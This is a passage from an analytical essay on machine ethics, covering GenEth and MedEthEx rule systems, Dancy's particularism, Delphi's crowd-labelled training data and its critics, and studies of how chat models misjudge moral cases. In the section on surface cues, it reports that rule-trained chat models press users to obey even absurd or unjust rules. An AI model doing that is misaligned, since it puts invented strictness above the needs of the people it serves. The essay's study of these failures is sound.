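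JEREMY, the utilitarian program, multiplies each pleasure by its probability and adds the results, a design that assumes addition is the right way to combine them. A sum with a constant also gives the same 18 answers as MedEthEx, even though MedEthEx seems not to be additive, since doubt about a patient's autonomy changes its advice when he faces death but not when he has nothing to lose. A system whose only outputs are "accept" and "try again" provides little evidence about whether its features add up, because the underlying scores can change a good deal without changing the answer. Testing Kagan's point would require judgments of how wrong an act is.

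### Can a rule cope with holism?

Generalists, the philosophers who defend moral principles, can reply to Dancy by building the exceptions into the feature. If promises to do something immoral don't count, the real feature is a promise to do something that isn't immoral. If promises made under threat don't count either, the feature can exclude those too. Dancy objects that this confuses a reason with the conditions that allow it to be one. The absence of a threat allows your promise to give you a reason, but it isn't itself a reason to do what you promised. The longer description guarantees that a reason is present, but Dancy doesn't think such a guarantee is needed.

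This is a serious objection to a theory of what reasons are, but it matters less to someone building a system. A program can use "valid promise" as a feature whether or not each part of the definition is a reason. But whoever has to detect a valid promise must check for every exception.

Another reply is to choose features that already carry moral weight. A visit from you may matter to your son only because you promised it, while the promise itself always matters. On this view, features such as justice and keeping promises always count in the same direction, for or against an act, and the direction of all other features varies. GenEth's duties mostly follow this pattern. "Respect for autonomy" is much less likely to count against an act than "does what the patient says", because a rater has already decided that the patient's words deserve respect. Dancy doubts that even virtues such as consideration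 always count in an act's favor. Garrett Cullity, in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, uses "weak particularism" for the intermediate position that some considerations vary in direction and others do not. If that position is right, the method can work for only some features, and the designer has to know which ones.

The most useful reply for a programmer accepts holism but denies that it rules out principles. A feature may count for an act in one case and against it in another, but it may do so in regular ways that a rule can state. Kant arguably thought that promoting someone's happiness counts in an act's favor only when the act is otherwise permissible, which is a holistic principle. Dancy answers that if reasons are holistic, it would be a "cosmic accident" for neat principles to fit them. Generalists respond that this depends on what goodness and rightness are, which holism alone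 doesn't settle.

GenEth can't express such a rule, because its rules only set minimums. Other forms of rule allow exceptions. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) chose a logic for their chatbot in which a conclusion holds unless a further fact rules it out. They chose it because ethical rules tolerate exceptions. In that logic, being considerate could count in favor of an act unless the act helps a torturer, but someone would still have to add "torturer" to the list of features.

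Dancy's particularism goes further than holism and denies that moral thought depends on principles at all. In a 2007 criticism of this view, the philosopher Selim Berker pointed out that particularists deny that any finite formula can combine the reasons in a case into a verdict. But if nothing general connects reasons to verdicts, it is hard to say what it means for a feature to "count in favor" of an act.

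### Must there be a pattern?

Jackson and colleagues argue that moral words would be unusable without a pattern behind them. We learn "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new acts. If right acts had nothing in common that a learner could pick up, we could not explain why we agree about new cases. So the ordinary facts must contain some pattern that a principle can describe.

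Dancy compares moral competence with knowing the word "and". The word joins two items in a list, but does something different in "two and two make four" and something else in "the smoke rose higher and higher". English speakers understand all these uses without a single core meaning to rely on. He suggests that someone who understands cruelty similarly knows a range of differences that cruelty can make and can recognize a new one.

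The comparison shows that we can learn a word with many uses, but it doesn't explain how we recognize a new use. The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that a person who judges well in a full range of new situations must be responding to a finite number of features, which a finite number of other conditions switch on or off in regular ways. Critics reply that they set the standard for good judgment too high, since even wise people can misjudge utterly new circumstances.

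Even if the pattern exists, it might be far too long to write down. Particularists and generalists both accept that two acts can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way, so in principle one could list every possible situation with its verdict. Both sides refuse to call such a list a principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing. GenEth could produce a small version of this list by giving every training case its own alternative, and it would then match the ethicist perfectly on the cases she had already answered. The pattern argument gives some reason to think that moral judgment is learnable, but no reason to think that three or five features are enough to learn it.

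### A learned rule over coded features

A system with a fixed list of features can use a less rigid rule than GenEth's. In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on cases of killing and letting die. As Anderson and Anderson describe it, the network classified each act as acceptable or unacceptable based on the act's motives and consequences. People coded those features for the network, and it learned how to combine them from the training cases.

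A network with enough units between its inputs and its output can learn any rule over a finite set of coded cases. It could learn that killing is much worse than letting die when the motive is money but no worse when the motive is revenge, or that a feature counts for or against an act depending on which other features are present. This gives it the flexibility that Dancy and Kagan ask for, but makes it harder to interpret than a list of minimums. The network also can't respond to anything outside its coding. If the code doesn't record whether the victim consented, the network must give the same answer for a case of euthanasia and a murder with the same coded motive and outcome.

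Dancy suggested that neural networks could help explain how people classify situations without following principles. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini used further network models to question this and argued that Dancy's view has trouble explaining why some analogies are closer than others. If two cases can be more or less alike, there must be respects in which they are alike. Guarini suggested that statements such as "killing counts against an act" are attempts to describe those respects. On that account, a network can learn without principles in its code, but people still need something like principles to describe what it has learned.

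### Missing features

A hand-built system can fail on a new case because its list omits a feature, someone rates a feature wrongly, or its rule has a gap or contradicts itself. These faults need different repairs, and it is often unclear from a wrong answer which one caused it.

Suppose a patient with infectious tuberculosis refuses treatment because of a lifelong religious belief. MedEthEx's duties concern only the patient, so it advises the worker to accept the refusal, just as it would if the disease were not contagious. Lowering the harm rating to include the danger to other people wouldn't change this advice, because MedEthEx recommends accepting every fully autonomous refusal, however severe the harm. To account for that danger, the program needs another feature and cases that show how to weigh it.

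A feature on the list can also be too coarse. The chatbot designed by Dyoub and colleagues learns rules for when a sales reply is unethical, using only three conditions: whether the reply lacks supporting evidence, spreads a false belief or exploits the customer's emotions. They write that it is unethical to stir up fear or sadness to manipulate a customer. But one of their training examples exploits emotions without spreading a false belief, and it is labelled not unethical. The rule learned at that point therefore classifies spreading a false belief as unethical and has no condition about emotions. The emotion condition seems to cover both a touching advertisement and real manipulation, so the program can't distinguish them. It also can't identify a reply as unethical for giving away another customer's address, because none of the three conditions covers privacy.

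A more general weakness of rows of ratings is that they don't record which person each rating is about. Suppose an operation will hurt one person, and a different person has consented to it. If the features are "harm" and "consent", this case gets the same ratings as one where the person being hurt consented. A designer can fix this by adding the feature "consent of the person harmed", but only if they foresee the problem.

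### Wrong ratings

Some disputes about ratings are disputes about what a feature means. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, discuss a system that reminds patients to take medication. A patient doesn't want a pill that would make him slightly more comfortable, and the system must decide whether to notify the person overseeing his care. In their reconstruction of the Andersons' method, notifying rates +1 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy, while not notifying rates −1 and +2. The Andersons conclude that the system should not notify the overseer.

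Hooker and Kim deny that notifying the overseer violates the patient's autonomy. On their account, an action follows a plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this", and you violate someone's autonomy only when your plan interferes with theirs. Suppose you plan to cross the road when no cars are coming. I interfere with that plan if I drag you back from an empty road, but not if I drag you out of the path of a car you haven't seen, because you never planned to cross in front of a car. The patient may prefer that nobody tells the overseer, but that preference isn't a plan, and telling the overseer doesn't stop the patient from doing anything.

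Hooker and Kim's definition of autonomy is precise, but it doesn't cover the patient's reasonable potential complaint that his refusal was private. If they are right about autonomy, the Andersons' list may need privacy as a separate feature, and what looked like a wrong rating was partly a missing feature. GenEth can't be used to tell a wrong rating from a missing feature, because people supply both the ratings and the list.

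### Gaps and contradictions in the rule

A rule can fail even when the features and ratings are right. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car must either leave the driver alone or take control and hold the lane. Taking control scores two points better on staying in lane, but leaving the driver alone scores four points better on preventing harm. GenEth's driving principle ranks one act above another if it is at least one point better on either feature, so it ranks each of these acts above the other.

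Treating this result as a tie is no better than treating it as a contradiction. Anderson and Anderson allow acts to be equally preferable, but a tie here would mean that hitting a pedestrian is no worse than briefly leaving a lane.

In the driving example, taking control always lowers autonomy by two points. The other four differentials can combine in 3,645 ways on GenEth's scales, and in 2,575 of them (71%) the printed principle ranks each act above the other. This shows how little six cases constrain the principle, but not how often a real car would face the contradiction, since many of these combinations would never occur on a road. GenEth raises each minimum only as far as the reversed cases require, so anything the ethicist hasn't ruled out stays in the principle.

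Adding the pedestrian as a seventh case would force the program to tighten the clause about lanes. The designers could also have the program apply the principle in both directions before it acts, and ask for help if the principle prefers each act to the other. A weighted sum would avoid this kind of contradiction, because reversing the acts only changes the sign of the total. With the weights that fit the six driving cases, leaving the driver alone scores six points higher than taking control.

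MedEthEx can fail to give a verdict even when one act is plainly better. Suppose one act is better than another by one point on autonomy and one point on non-maleficence, and the two are equal on beneficence. MedEthEx's relation "supersedes" doesn't rank the first act above the second, because the program built the relation only for conflicts between duties. This gap is hard to see in the short version of the rule, which ends with "otherwise accept". A designer could close it by adding a line that says an act is preferable if it is better on some duty and worse on none. That line is probably missing because people find it too obvious to mention.

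### Adding features and leaving decisions to people

Anderson and Anderson know that rules over fixed attributes have limits. They reply that GenEth's list isn't fixed, because the program can add features and widen scales whenever the cases require it. This is a good reply while an ethicist is training the system, but GenEth detects a missing feature only when somebody gives opposite answers to two cases with identical ratings. Once the system is in use, nobody supplies a second answer, so a missing feature goes undetected and the tuberculosis patient gets the advice that fits his ratings.

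The Andersons' other safeguard is to keep humans in the loop where the ethics isn't settled. They recommend this in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint paper with separate statements from each contributor. Adam Poulsen, who works on care robots, would restrict machines' ethical decisions to limited situations fixed in advance. This would reduce the number of surprises, provided the machine can recognize when it has left those situations.

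Ben Byford, another contributor, points out that waiting for a person is often impractical. A car may have to act faster than anyone can think, and its passenger may not be paying attention. Hooker and Kim note that declining to choose is itself a choice. A car that hands control back just before a crash has still affected who gets hurt. The Andersons' policy works much better in a hospital, where a worker usually has time to consult someone, than on a road.

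### The deontological critique

Hooker and Kim object to training any system on ethicists' intuitions. They argue that intuitions respond to morally irrelevant cues and that professionals' intuitions are not much better than other people's. Their evidence for the second claim is indirect. They acknowledge in a footnote that the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behavior and doesn't directly study their intuitions. They also argue that since engineers build autonomous vehicles to avoid human error, machine ethics should avoid human intuition. But the errors that cause crashes are mostly lapses of attention and control, which a vehicle can avoid without a different source of moral judgments.

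Hooker and Kim also object that it makes no sense for the value of a person's autonomy to depend on how many people would profit from violating it, as it does in the Andersons' system. For example, a company might be able to raise its share price by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point of benefit, the system must rate the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001 to prevent the false testimony. If there is only one shareholder, −2 is enough.

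This is a strong objection to a weighted sum, but the Andersons' systems don't add up their duties. A threshold can rule out any act that reduces autonomy by more than a certain amount, whatever the benefit, and MedEthEx already does this for fully autonomous refusals. The example is still hard to rate, because someone has to fit the gains of 10,000 people onto a short scale of integers and, if several people's autonomy is at stake, use one number for all of them.

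Hooker and Kim would replace intuitions with tests of consistency. A plan passes the main test only if you could still rationally expect it to work if everybody with the same reasons acted on it. Suppose you steal a watch because you want one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would lock up its watches and you couldn't get away with it, so the plan fails the test. A second principle forbids interfering with other people's plans, and a third requires choosing the most useful of the remaining options.

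The verdict depends heavily on how one describes the plan. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who uses the siren to get to an appointment with his boss on time. If his reasons are that he is late for this kind of appointment and the traffic is heavy, the plan passes the test, because those circumstances are so rare that the city wouldn't crack down on siren use even if every driver did the same. If his reason is that being on time really matters to him, the plan fails, because drivers would use their sirens constantly. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that is true to the agent's reasoning. The driver would presumably also use the siren if he were late to collect his children, so the appointment with his boss is not his real reason.

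That requirement is sensible, but someone has to work out the real reason. Hooker and Kim accept that humans must identify the plans and judge what it is rational to believe about their effects. They think they have removed moral intuition because they regard these as matters of fact. But choosing which details of a situation to describe is close to what GenEth's ethicist does when she names the features of a case, and a mistake in that choice can make a forbidden act count as permitted.

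## How does a system learn moral features from examples?

Delphi's designers collected short descriptions of everyday situations, along with people's judgments of them, and trained a language model to produce the judgment from the description. Nobody gives Delphi a list of duties or rates an act −2 for harm, so any moral features the model uses either formed during that training or were already in the network.

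### The Norm Bank

The collection is called the Commonsense Norm Bank, and nearly all of its 1.7 million examples come from four earlier datasets. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier and longer account of Delphi, lists the size of each.

| Dataset | Contents | Where the labels come from | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Situations from Reddit, an advice column and short stories | Crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about each situation | 1,449,134 |
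| Moral Stories | Stories in which a character could act well or badly | Crowdworkers wrote one act to follow a norm and one to break it | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Social media posts | Crowdworkers marked posts as offensive or lewd | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Short everyday scenarios with clear answers | Crowdworkers labelled each act acceptable or not | 20,948 |

The other 28,296 examples compare two acts, and the researchers mostly set them aside.

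Social Chemistry supplies almost 90% of the examples. Each of its rules of thumb pairs a judgment with an action, such as "it's rude" with "running the blender at 5am". It has about 292,000 rules, so each became about five examples on average.

The researchers used templates to multiply the examples. In one story, Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags. Two examples give only this act, one as a statement and the other as a question about whether it is okay. Two more add that Mike has failed a big test and is frustrated, and the last two also give his intention, to work off the frustration. All six have the same answer, "It's fine". The Norm Bank's 1.7 million examples therefore come from far fewer separate human judgments.

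Other templates produce statements to agree or disagree with. For example, a program takes the rule that it is kind to protect the feelings of others, changes "kind" to "rude" to make a false statement, and pairs that statement with the answer "no, it is kind". The researchers also varied the grammar ("ate pizza", "eating pizza") so that small changes in wording would matter less.

### Training and outputs

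Jiang and colleagues built Delphi on UNICORN, an existing version of the language model T5-11B with further training on questions about everyday common sense. They reasoned that moral judgment often depends on practical knowledge. For example, to judge whether you may ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, you have to know what the current would do. T5-11B, made by Google, has 11 billion adjustable numbers and had already learned from a large amount of general text. UNICORN's further training made little difference to Delphi's accuracy at separating bad acts from all others, which was 93.5% with it and 93.3% without it.

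During training, the model reads a description and assigns a probability to the recorded answer. The training procedure then adjusts the network's numbers to make that answer more probable. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, a critique of Delphi, write the likely objective as making this sum as small as possible:

**−Σ log p(j | s)**

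Here s is the description of a situation, j is the judgment a person gave, and the sum runs over all the examples. If the model gives the recorded judgment a probability of 0.5, that example adds 0.69 to the sum, and at a probability of 0.99 it adds only 0.01. The formula has no term for harm or promises. The model will learn a pattern that tracks harm if that helps to predict people's answers, and it will learn any other pattern that helps. Jiang and colleagues adjusted the model 400,000 times, using 16 examples each time.

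Delphi outputs a class and a short phrase, but no reason for either. When the input describes a situation, the class is positive, negative or "discretionary", which means the decision is up to the individual. The phrase might be "it's rude" or "you shouldn't". When the input is a statement, such as "women cannot be scientists", the class is agree or disagree and the phrase might be "no, women can".

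### What the model must represent

Delphi rates killing a bear as wrong, even to please a child, but as okay to save a child. It rates exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong, so the word "save" doesn't determine the rating by itself.

The model needs at least a measure of how bad the act is and a measure of how far the purpose excuses it. Suppose killing a bear scores −2, exploding a nuclear bomb −10, saving a child +4 and pleasing a child +1. Adding the scores gives the right verdict in all four cases. This rule would combine scores in the same way as a weighted sum of duties, except that training would have found the scores. They might attach to particular phrases rather than to a general feature such as rescue.

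Other answers need more than addition. Jiang and colleagues include these four among their examples:

| | During working hours | Outside working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a friend's phone call | Okay | Rude |
| Ignoring the boss's phone call | Wrong | Okay |

Separate scores for the caller and the time cannot produce this table, because the friend's row requires "during working hours" to score higher than "outside working hours" and the boss's row requires it to score lower. Delphi must therefore represent some combination of caller and time. This looks like Dancy's holism, because being at work counts in favor of ignoring one caller and against ignoring the other. A generalist could reply that the real feature is neglecting your job, which always counts against an act. The four answers would be the same whether Delphi learned that feature or learned which callers go with which hours.

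### How well Delphi predicts judgments

Delphi's best-known result is that it agrees with people on 92.8% of examples it had not trained on. The researchers sampled 1,000 situations and 1,000 statements, and three crowdworkers rated whether each phrase Delphi gave in response was plausible. The majority accepted 91.2% of the phrases about situations and 94.3% of those about statements, which average to 92.8%. On a stricter test, which required Delphi to classify acts as positive, discretionary or negative, it chose the right class 80.4% of the time.

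The test examples came from the same datasets and templates as the training examples, so this accuracy shows that Delphi can predict more judgments of the same kind. To test it on less familiar cases, the researchers wrote 259 situations by hand, starting with simple acts and then adding or changing context. Delphi was right on 88.7% of them. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, was right on 75.4% when its prompt included three solved examples and 72.6% when it included thirty. Jiang and colleagues report a lead of 16.1 points, which compares Delphi with the weaker GPT-3 result. They also found that when added context shifted people's judgments, Delphi's answers always shifted in the same direction, but agreement fell to 74.5% when they also counted the size of the shift.

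Two experiments on a smaller version of T5 suggest where this ability comes from. The first varied the amount of training data. The model scored 86.9% with 0.1% of the data, or about 1,400 examples, and 93.2% with all of it. Always giving the most common answer would score about 62%, so the first 1,400 examples brought most of the improvement and the other 1.39 million added about six points. 1,400 examples seem too few to teach a model about blenders, funerals and bears. More likely, T5 had already learned most of what it needed from general text, and the examples mainly taught it which answers to give.

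The second experiment compared bare acts, such as "speaking", with compound ones, such as "speaking loudly in a library". A model trained only on bare acts reached 87.1%, while one trained on a mixture reached 89.7% with a seventh as many examples. Some of this advantage probably comes from the test, because about 93% of the situations in the Norm Bank are compound. The 87.1% may be more surprising, since that model's training data had almost no examples of context changing a verdict.

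### The choices that people still make

Designers still make choices when a system learns from examples, and several of these choices shaped what Delphi could learn. The first was where to find situations. Talat and colleagues point out that "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their quarrels, supplies all or much of the material in three of the source datasets. Delphi's training data therefore includes many situations involving roommates, weddings and former partners. ETHICS leaves out divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

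The choice of judges also affected what the model learned. Talat and colleagues argue that a model trained on the answers of mostly white American crowdworkers can at best reproduce the views that group held at the time.

The researchers supplied some of Delphi's moral vocabulary themselves. Examples from ETHICS and Social Bias Frames had only a good-or-bad label, so the team wrote lists of suitable phrases and sampled from them. They also included Social Bias Frames to counter racism and sexism in what the model would learn, which is a defensible moral decision, but one made by the designers rather than the crowd.

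The most consequential choice may have been to merge moral judgments with other kinds. Delphi labels throwing a meatball rude and drinking soy milk with a soy allergy bad. It outputs "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee if you're pregnant and for drinking coffee if you're Mormon. Talat and colleagues object that this mixes medical advice and religious rules with ethics. Jiang and colleagues merged moral and social norms on purpose, citing moral psychologists who argue that no coherent line separates them. Even if no such line separates morals from manners, that doesn't make an allergy a moral matter. All these cases count as negative in training, so a learned feature that predicts the negative class may track whatever people advise against rather than wrongness in particular.

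### Rawls's procedure

Jiang and colleagues trace their approach to a 1951 paper by John Rawls. In their account, Rawls proposed presenting many moral situations to many people and looking for patterns in their judgments. Shared patterns would be less likely to reflect one person's quirks. A philosopher could then state the patterns as general principles, which Rawls called "explications", and extend them to new situations. Rawls meant this as a thought experiment and never carried it out.

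The procedure is attractive partly because it doesn't require a position on whether moral truths exist independently of what people think. Jiang and colleagues compare it to guessing the number of marbles in a jar, where the average of many guesses can be closer to the truth than a single guess. People's combined judgments might similarly approach moral truths if there are any, and if there aren't, the procedure still describes the moral views people share.

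Delphi's designers also argue that computers are bad at applying abstract rules to real situations. For example, when a lie would protect a loved one's feelings, the norm against lying conflicts with the norm against hurting people, and neither norm settles which should win. Ross didn't provide a rule for settling such conflicts either. GenEth's designers relied instead on an ethicist's answers to a handful of cases, and Delphi's used answers from a crowd. The argument about abstract rules was stronger in 2021 than it is now, because current chat models can follow fairly abstract written instructions.

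Delphi also leaves out Rawls's last step, which is to state principles that other people can read and dispute. Its training instead produces 11 billion numerical parameters. Rawls later argued, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), that principles should also correct people's judgments, a method known as reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi covers only the half of this method that starts from judgments, and they experimented with adding written rules.

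### The case against averaging moral opinion

Talat and colleagues think the whole task is a mistake and call such models "unsafe at any accuracy". They contrast moral questions with a contest in which visitors guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the true weight, which anyone could check, but they deny that moral questions have answers of that kind. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudiced views about Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could repeat that prejudice as a moral judgment. Many people once accepted slavery. Societies revise such views through argument and dissent, which an average of existing opinions cannot replace. No one is clearly accountable for the model's answers either, since the crowdworkers have no control over how it recombines their judgments.

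They also reject the claim that Delphi merely describes what people believe, because telling someone that an act is wrong is prescriptive. In the longer paper, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi with the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them. But a survey reports what share of which population holds a view, while Delphi only outputs "it's wrong". An output such as "most American crowdworkers would disapprove" would be much closer to a survey. The researchers have also used Delphi to choose which sentences go into machine-written stories, where its verdicts act as a standard even if they are called descriptive.

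Talat and colleagues argue that a coherent moral standard can't come from contradictory judgments. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers always start from conflicting intuitions and then work to reconcile them. That is true of philosophers, but Delphi gives verdicts without reconciling the conflicting judgments.

In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues reply more briefly to a more general worry, that people disagree too much for anyone to teach morality to a machine. They cite research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds important similarities between people's moral systems, and suggest that a machine could learn the points of wide agreement. They add that norms differ between societies and change over time, and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. Their reply is a reasonable answer to the worry about disagreement, but it doesn't address the stronger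 objection that wide agreement doesn't make a view right.

Talat and colleagues would prefer instead to make machines safe the way seat belts make cars safe, without any attempt at moral judgment. This suits a tool with a narrow purpose, but it is harder to apply to a chat model that people ask for advice about their marriages, because almost any useful answer will favor one course of action over another.

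### How chat models learn without a moral dataset

Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi with the general models of its day on the Norm Bank. GPT-3 scored 60.2% with no examples in its prompt and 82.8% with thirty, and GPT-4, from 2023, scored 79.5% with none. Jiang and colleagues concluded that general training was not enough and that AI systems needed explicit moral teaching. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and their successors do well on similar questions without a training stage like Delphi's.

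Chat models first learn from pretraining, in which a network predicts the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing, much of it about people accusing, excusing, thanking and apologizing to one another. In a story where a man promises to collect his sister from the station but goes to a bar instead, the network will predict the sister's next words better if its hidden states represent that he broke a promise, and better still if they also represent whether he had a good excuse. The network can learn to do this without anyone labeling the story as a case of promise-breaking.

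GPT-3's results offer some evidence that this happens. Putting thirty examples in the prompt raised its accuracy at agreeing or disagreeing with moral statements from 68.1% to 82.2%, where guessing would score 50%. Examples in a prompt don't alter the network, and thirty are far too few to teach morality, so much of the necessary information must already have been in the network. On descriptions of situations, however, examples raised its accuracy only from 52.3% to 68.9%, barely above the 66.1% that comes from always giving the most common answer.

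Developers then train the model on preferences. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to Paul Christiano and colleagues, who showed that people's choices between pairs of outputs could replace a reward that programmers specify by hand. In the usual version, people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the chat model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Another AI model can also make the comparisons, sometimes guided by written principles.

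A comparison records which answer someone preferred, but not why. Suppose a user asks whether to reveal a friend's secret, and a rater prefers the answer that advises keeping it. The rater may care about loyalty or about the promise to keep quiet, or may just like the more polite answer. The reward model will learn any pattern that helps predict such choices. Preference training probably does more to change which learned features affect a model's answers than to create new ones. The experiment with 1,400 examples suggests this, though it didn't involve preferences.

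In a recent test, Machidon and colleagues had people relabel 500 items from ETHICS. On the 100 items about commonsense morality, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the majority of the human annotators 91%, 93% and 94% of the time. Over all 500 items, which also cover subjects such as justice and virtue, each model matched the majority on 88% or 89%. Two human annotators agreed with each other about as often. These figures aren't directly comparable with Delphi's 92.8% because the items differ, and some may have been in the models' pretraining data, since ETHICS has been public for years. But they are strong evidence that a model can predict ordinary moral judgments without training on a dataset built for that purpose.

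Accuracy varies a good deal with the task. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models averaged 78.5% on another 100 commonsense items from ETHICS. All six scored 100% on Moral Stories, where writers had made one act clearly good and the other clearly bad. They averaged only 30.9% when sorting Social Chemistry items into five categories, where guessing would score 20%. A model can evidently tell good acts from bad ones without being able to sort them into researchers' categories.

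Machidon and colleagues also asked people and models to pick the reasons for their verdicts from ten principles based on Ross's duties, including harm, promise-keeping and gratitude. They measured overlap as the number of principles both parties picked, divided by the number either picked. On commonsense items, the overlap between people and models was 0.35, not far below the 0.42 between one person and another. The three commercial models overlapped much more with each other, at 0.69. The reasons the models gave when asked may not be the features that produced their verdicts.

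Models' verdicts can also vary less than people's. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models come close to the average human preference in dilemmas about driverless cars, but choose almost the same way every time in cases where people are divided. Someone who asks several chat models about a hard case may therefore find less moral disagreement than someone who asks several friends.

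## How do learned systems fail on new situations?

A learned system will give a verdict on almost anything a person can describe, so its failures rarely show up as missing cases. Its verdict may depend on a word or a group's name instead of the harm that word or name usually accompanies. A detail that should matter may have no effect, or the verdict may change when someone rewords the question. These faults can occur together, but researchers test for them separately and have found all three in language models.

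### Surface cues

Jiang and colleagues admit that Delphi sometimes makes mistakes that people rarely make, such as judging "performing genocide if it creates jobs" to be acceptable. A good purpose doesn't always lead Delphi to judge an act acceptable, as its answer about the nuclear bomb showed, but the Norm Bank has few examples that weigh a vast harm against a general benefit. It mostly contains everyday situations, where a helpful purpose probably makes an act look better. Delphi may therefore have learned to treat phrases like "if it creates jobs" as signs that an act is acceptable, without any training examples that paired them with something like genocide.

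In an article for the Carnegie Council, the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan report that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for your own children as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. The first and last answers are sensible, but the middle two suggest that the size of the sum hardly affects the answer until it becomes absurd. An early version also rated it immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed your children. The crowdworkers who labelled Delphi's examples reasonably disliked violence, and "violently" usually appears in descriptions of someone getting hurt, but mashing potatoes hurts nobody. Many examples of this kind come from people who were trying to make Delphi fail, so they show that the fault exists but not how common it is.

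Jiang and colleagues measured how one kind of cue, the name of a social group, affected Delphi's judgments. They combined 213 identities with 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to make 8,094 prompts, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone should have all of these rights and counted any disagreement as an error. Delphi made errors on 1.3% of the prompts. The rate was highest for groups defined by wealth or class, at 6.07%, with errors affecting rich people as well as poor and homeless people. Delphi made no errors for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

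When the researchers changed the prompts to say that people "should have" each right, the error rate fell to 0.2%, or about 16 prompts. This suggests that many of the original errors weren't moral mistakes. "People from North Korea have the right to…" can be a claim about morality or about what happens in North Korea, and "no" may be a fair answer to the second. The remaining errors, which still involved homeless people and people from North Korea, are harder to excuse because the reworded prompts are plainly about what should be true.

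More recent models rely on different surface cues. The philosopher Seth Lazar describes one that his research group has studied in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* Developers train chat models to follow rules, and the models then push users to follow rules too, even absurd or unjust ones. Breaking a rule is often a sign of wrongdoing, but these models seem to treat it as wrong in itself.

The mood of a text can also act as a cue. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short descriptions of pleasant, neutral or unpleasant experiences, such as a picnic or a foul smell, before moral dilemmas. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small models, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. In dilemmas with an obviously better answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, an unpleasant text lowered Llama's probability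 of choosing the better act by more than 30 percentage points on average.

Most of that drop had little to do with mood, because pleasant and neutral texts lowered Llama's score too. In every model, the probability was at most a little over 10 points lower after unpleasant texts than after neutral ones. A separate test, in which Qwen3-4B judged other people's everyday acts, gave clearer evidence about mood. The model's probability of answering "It's wrong" was over 15 points higher after an unpleasant text than after a neutral one.

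Qwen's written reasoning suggests that it may have treated the task as predicting what the user would do. In one case, it based its answer partly on the possibility that a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, which would be relevant to such a prediction. Pretraining rewards this kind of prediction, and stories often use a bad day to explain bad behavior.

### Relevant features that go unnoticed

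Delphi's answers reflect some differences in custom. It labels greeting people with a kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also labels eating with your left hand in India or Sri Lanka "normal", although people there consider it unclean and offensive. Naming the country in the prompt does not change this verdict, probably because the American crowdworkers' judgments used to train Delphi contained little that linked the custom to those countries.

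Writers of moral dilemmas usually make the relevant features easy to notice. They leave out irrelevant details such as the weather, use words such as "steal" and "lie", and end with an explicit choice. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested how language models perform without this help. They first gave six models 12 dilemmas from published collections. Each model had to name the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a judgment and identify any further information it would need. Members of the public did the same tasks, and another 590 people chose the better answer from each pair they were shown.

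In a second experiment, the researchers took 12 unpublished stories, removed the morally loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. A new group of 586 people compared the answers. Kilov and colleagues report each model's results as log-odds, β, relative to the human answers. The formula 1/(1 + e^−β) converts these to the chance that a judge prefers the model's answer. The table gives this chance for the task of naming the relevant features, where its difference from 50% was statistically significant.

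| Model | Published dilemmas | New, cluttered stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

No model did worse than people on the published dilemmas, but three did worse on the new stories. In the second experiment, all six models did about as well as people on the later tasks of giving reasons and reaching a conclusion. So the models were mainly weak at noticing and weighing features, the part of the judgment that MedEthEx leaves to people.

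The gaps are modest, though, and the human answers were better than average because the researchers picked the best of four to six for each dilemma, but used each model's first answer. They did this in both experiments, so it doesn't explain why the models fell behind in the second. The new stories were both cluttered and unfamiliar, while the published dilemmas may have been in the models' training data. Either difference might explain the result, and the design doesn't separate their effects. Professional philosophers also did no better than members of the public on the new stories. Either their training doesn't help with this task, or the judges couldn't recognize a better answer.

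### The same question in different words

The news site 404 Media explains a bias in language models with an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The models tend to answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. These answers contradict each other, since you must either leave or stay.

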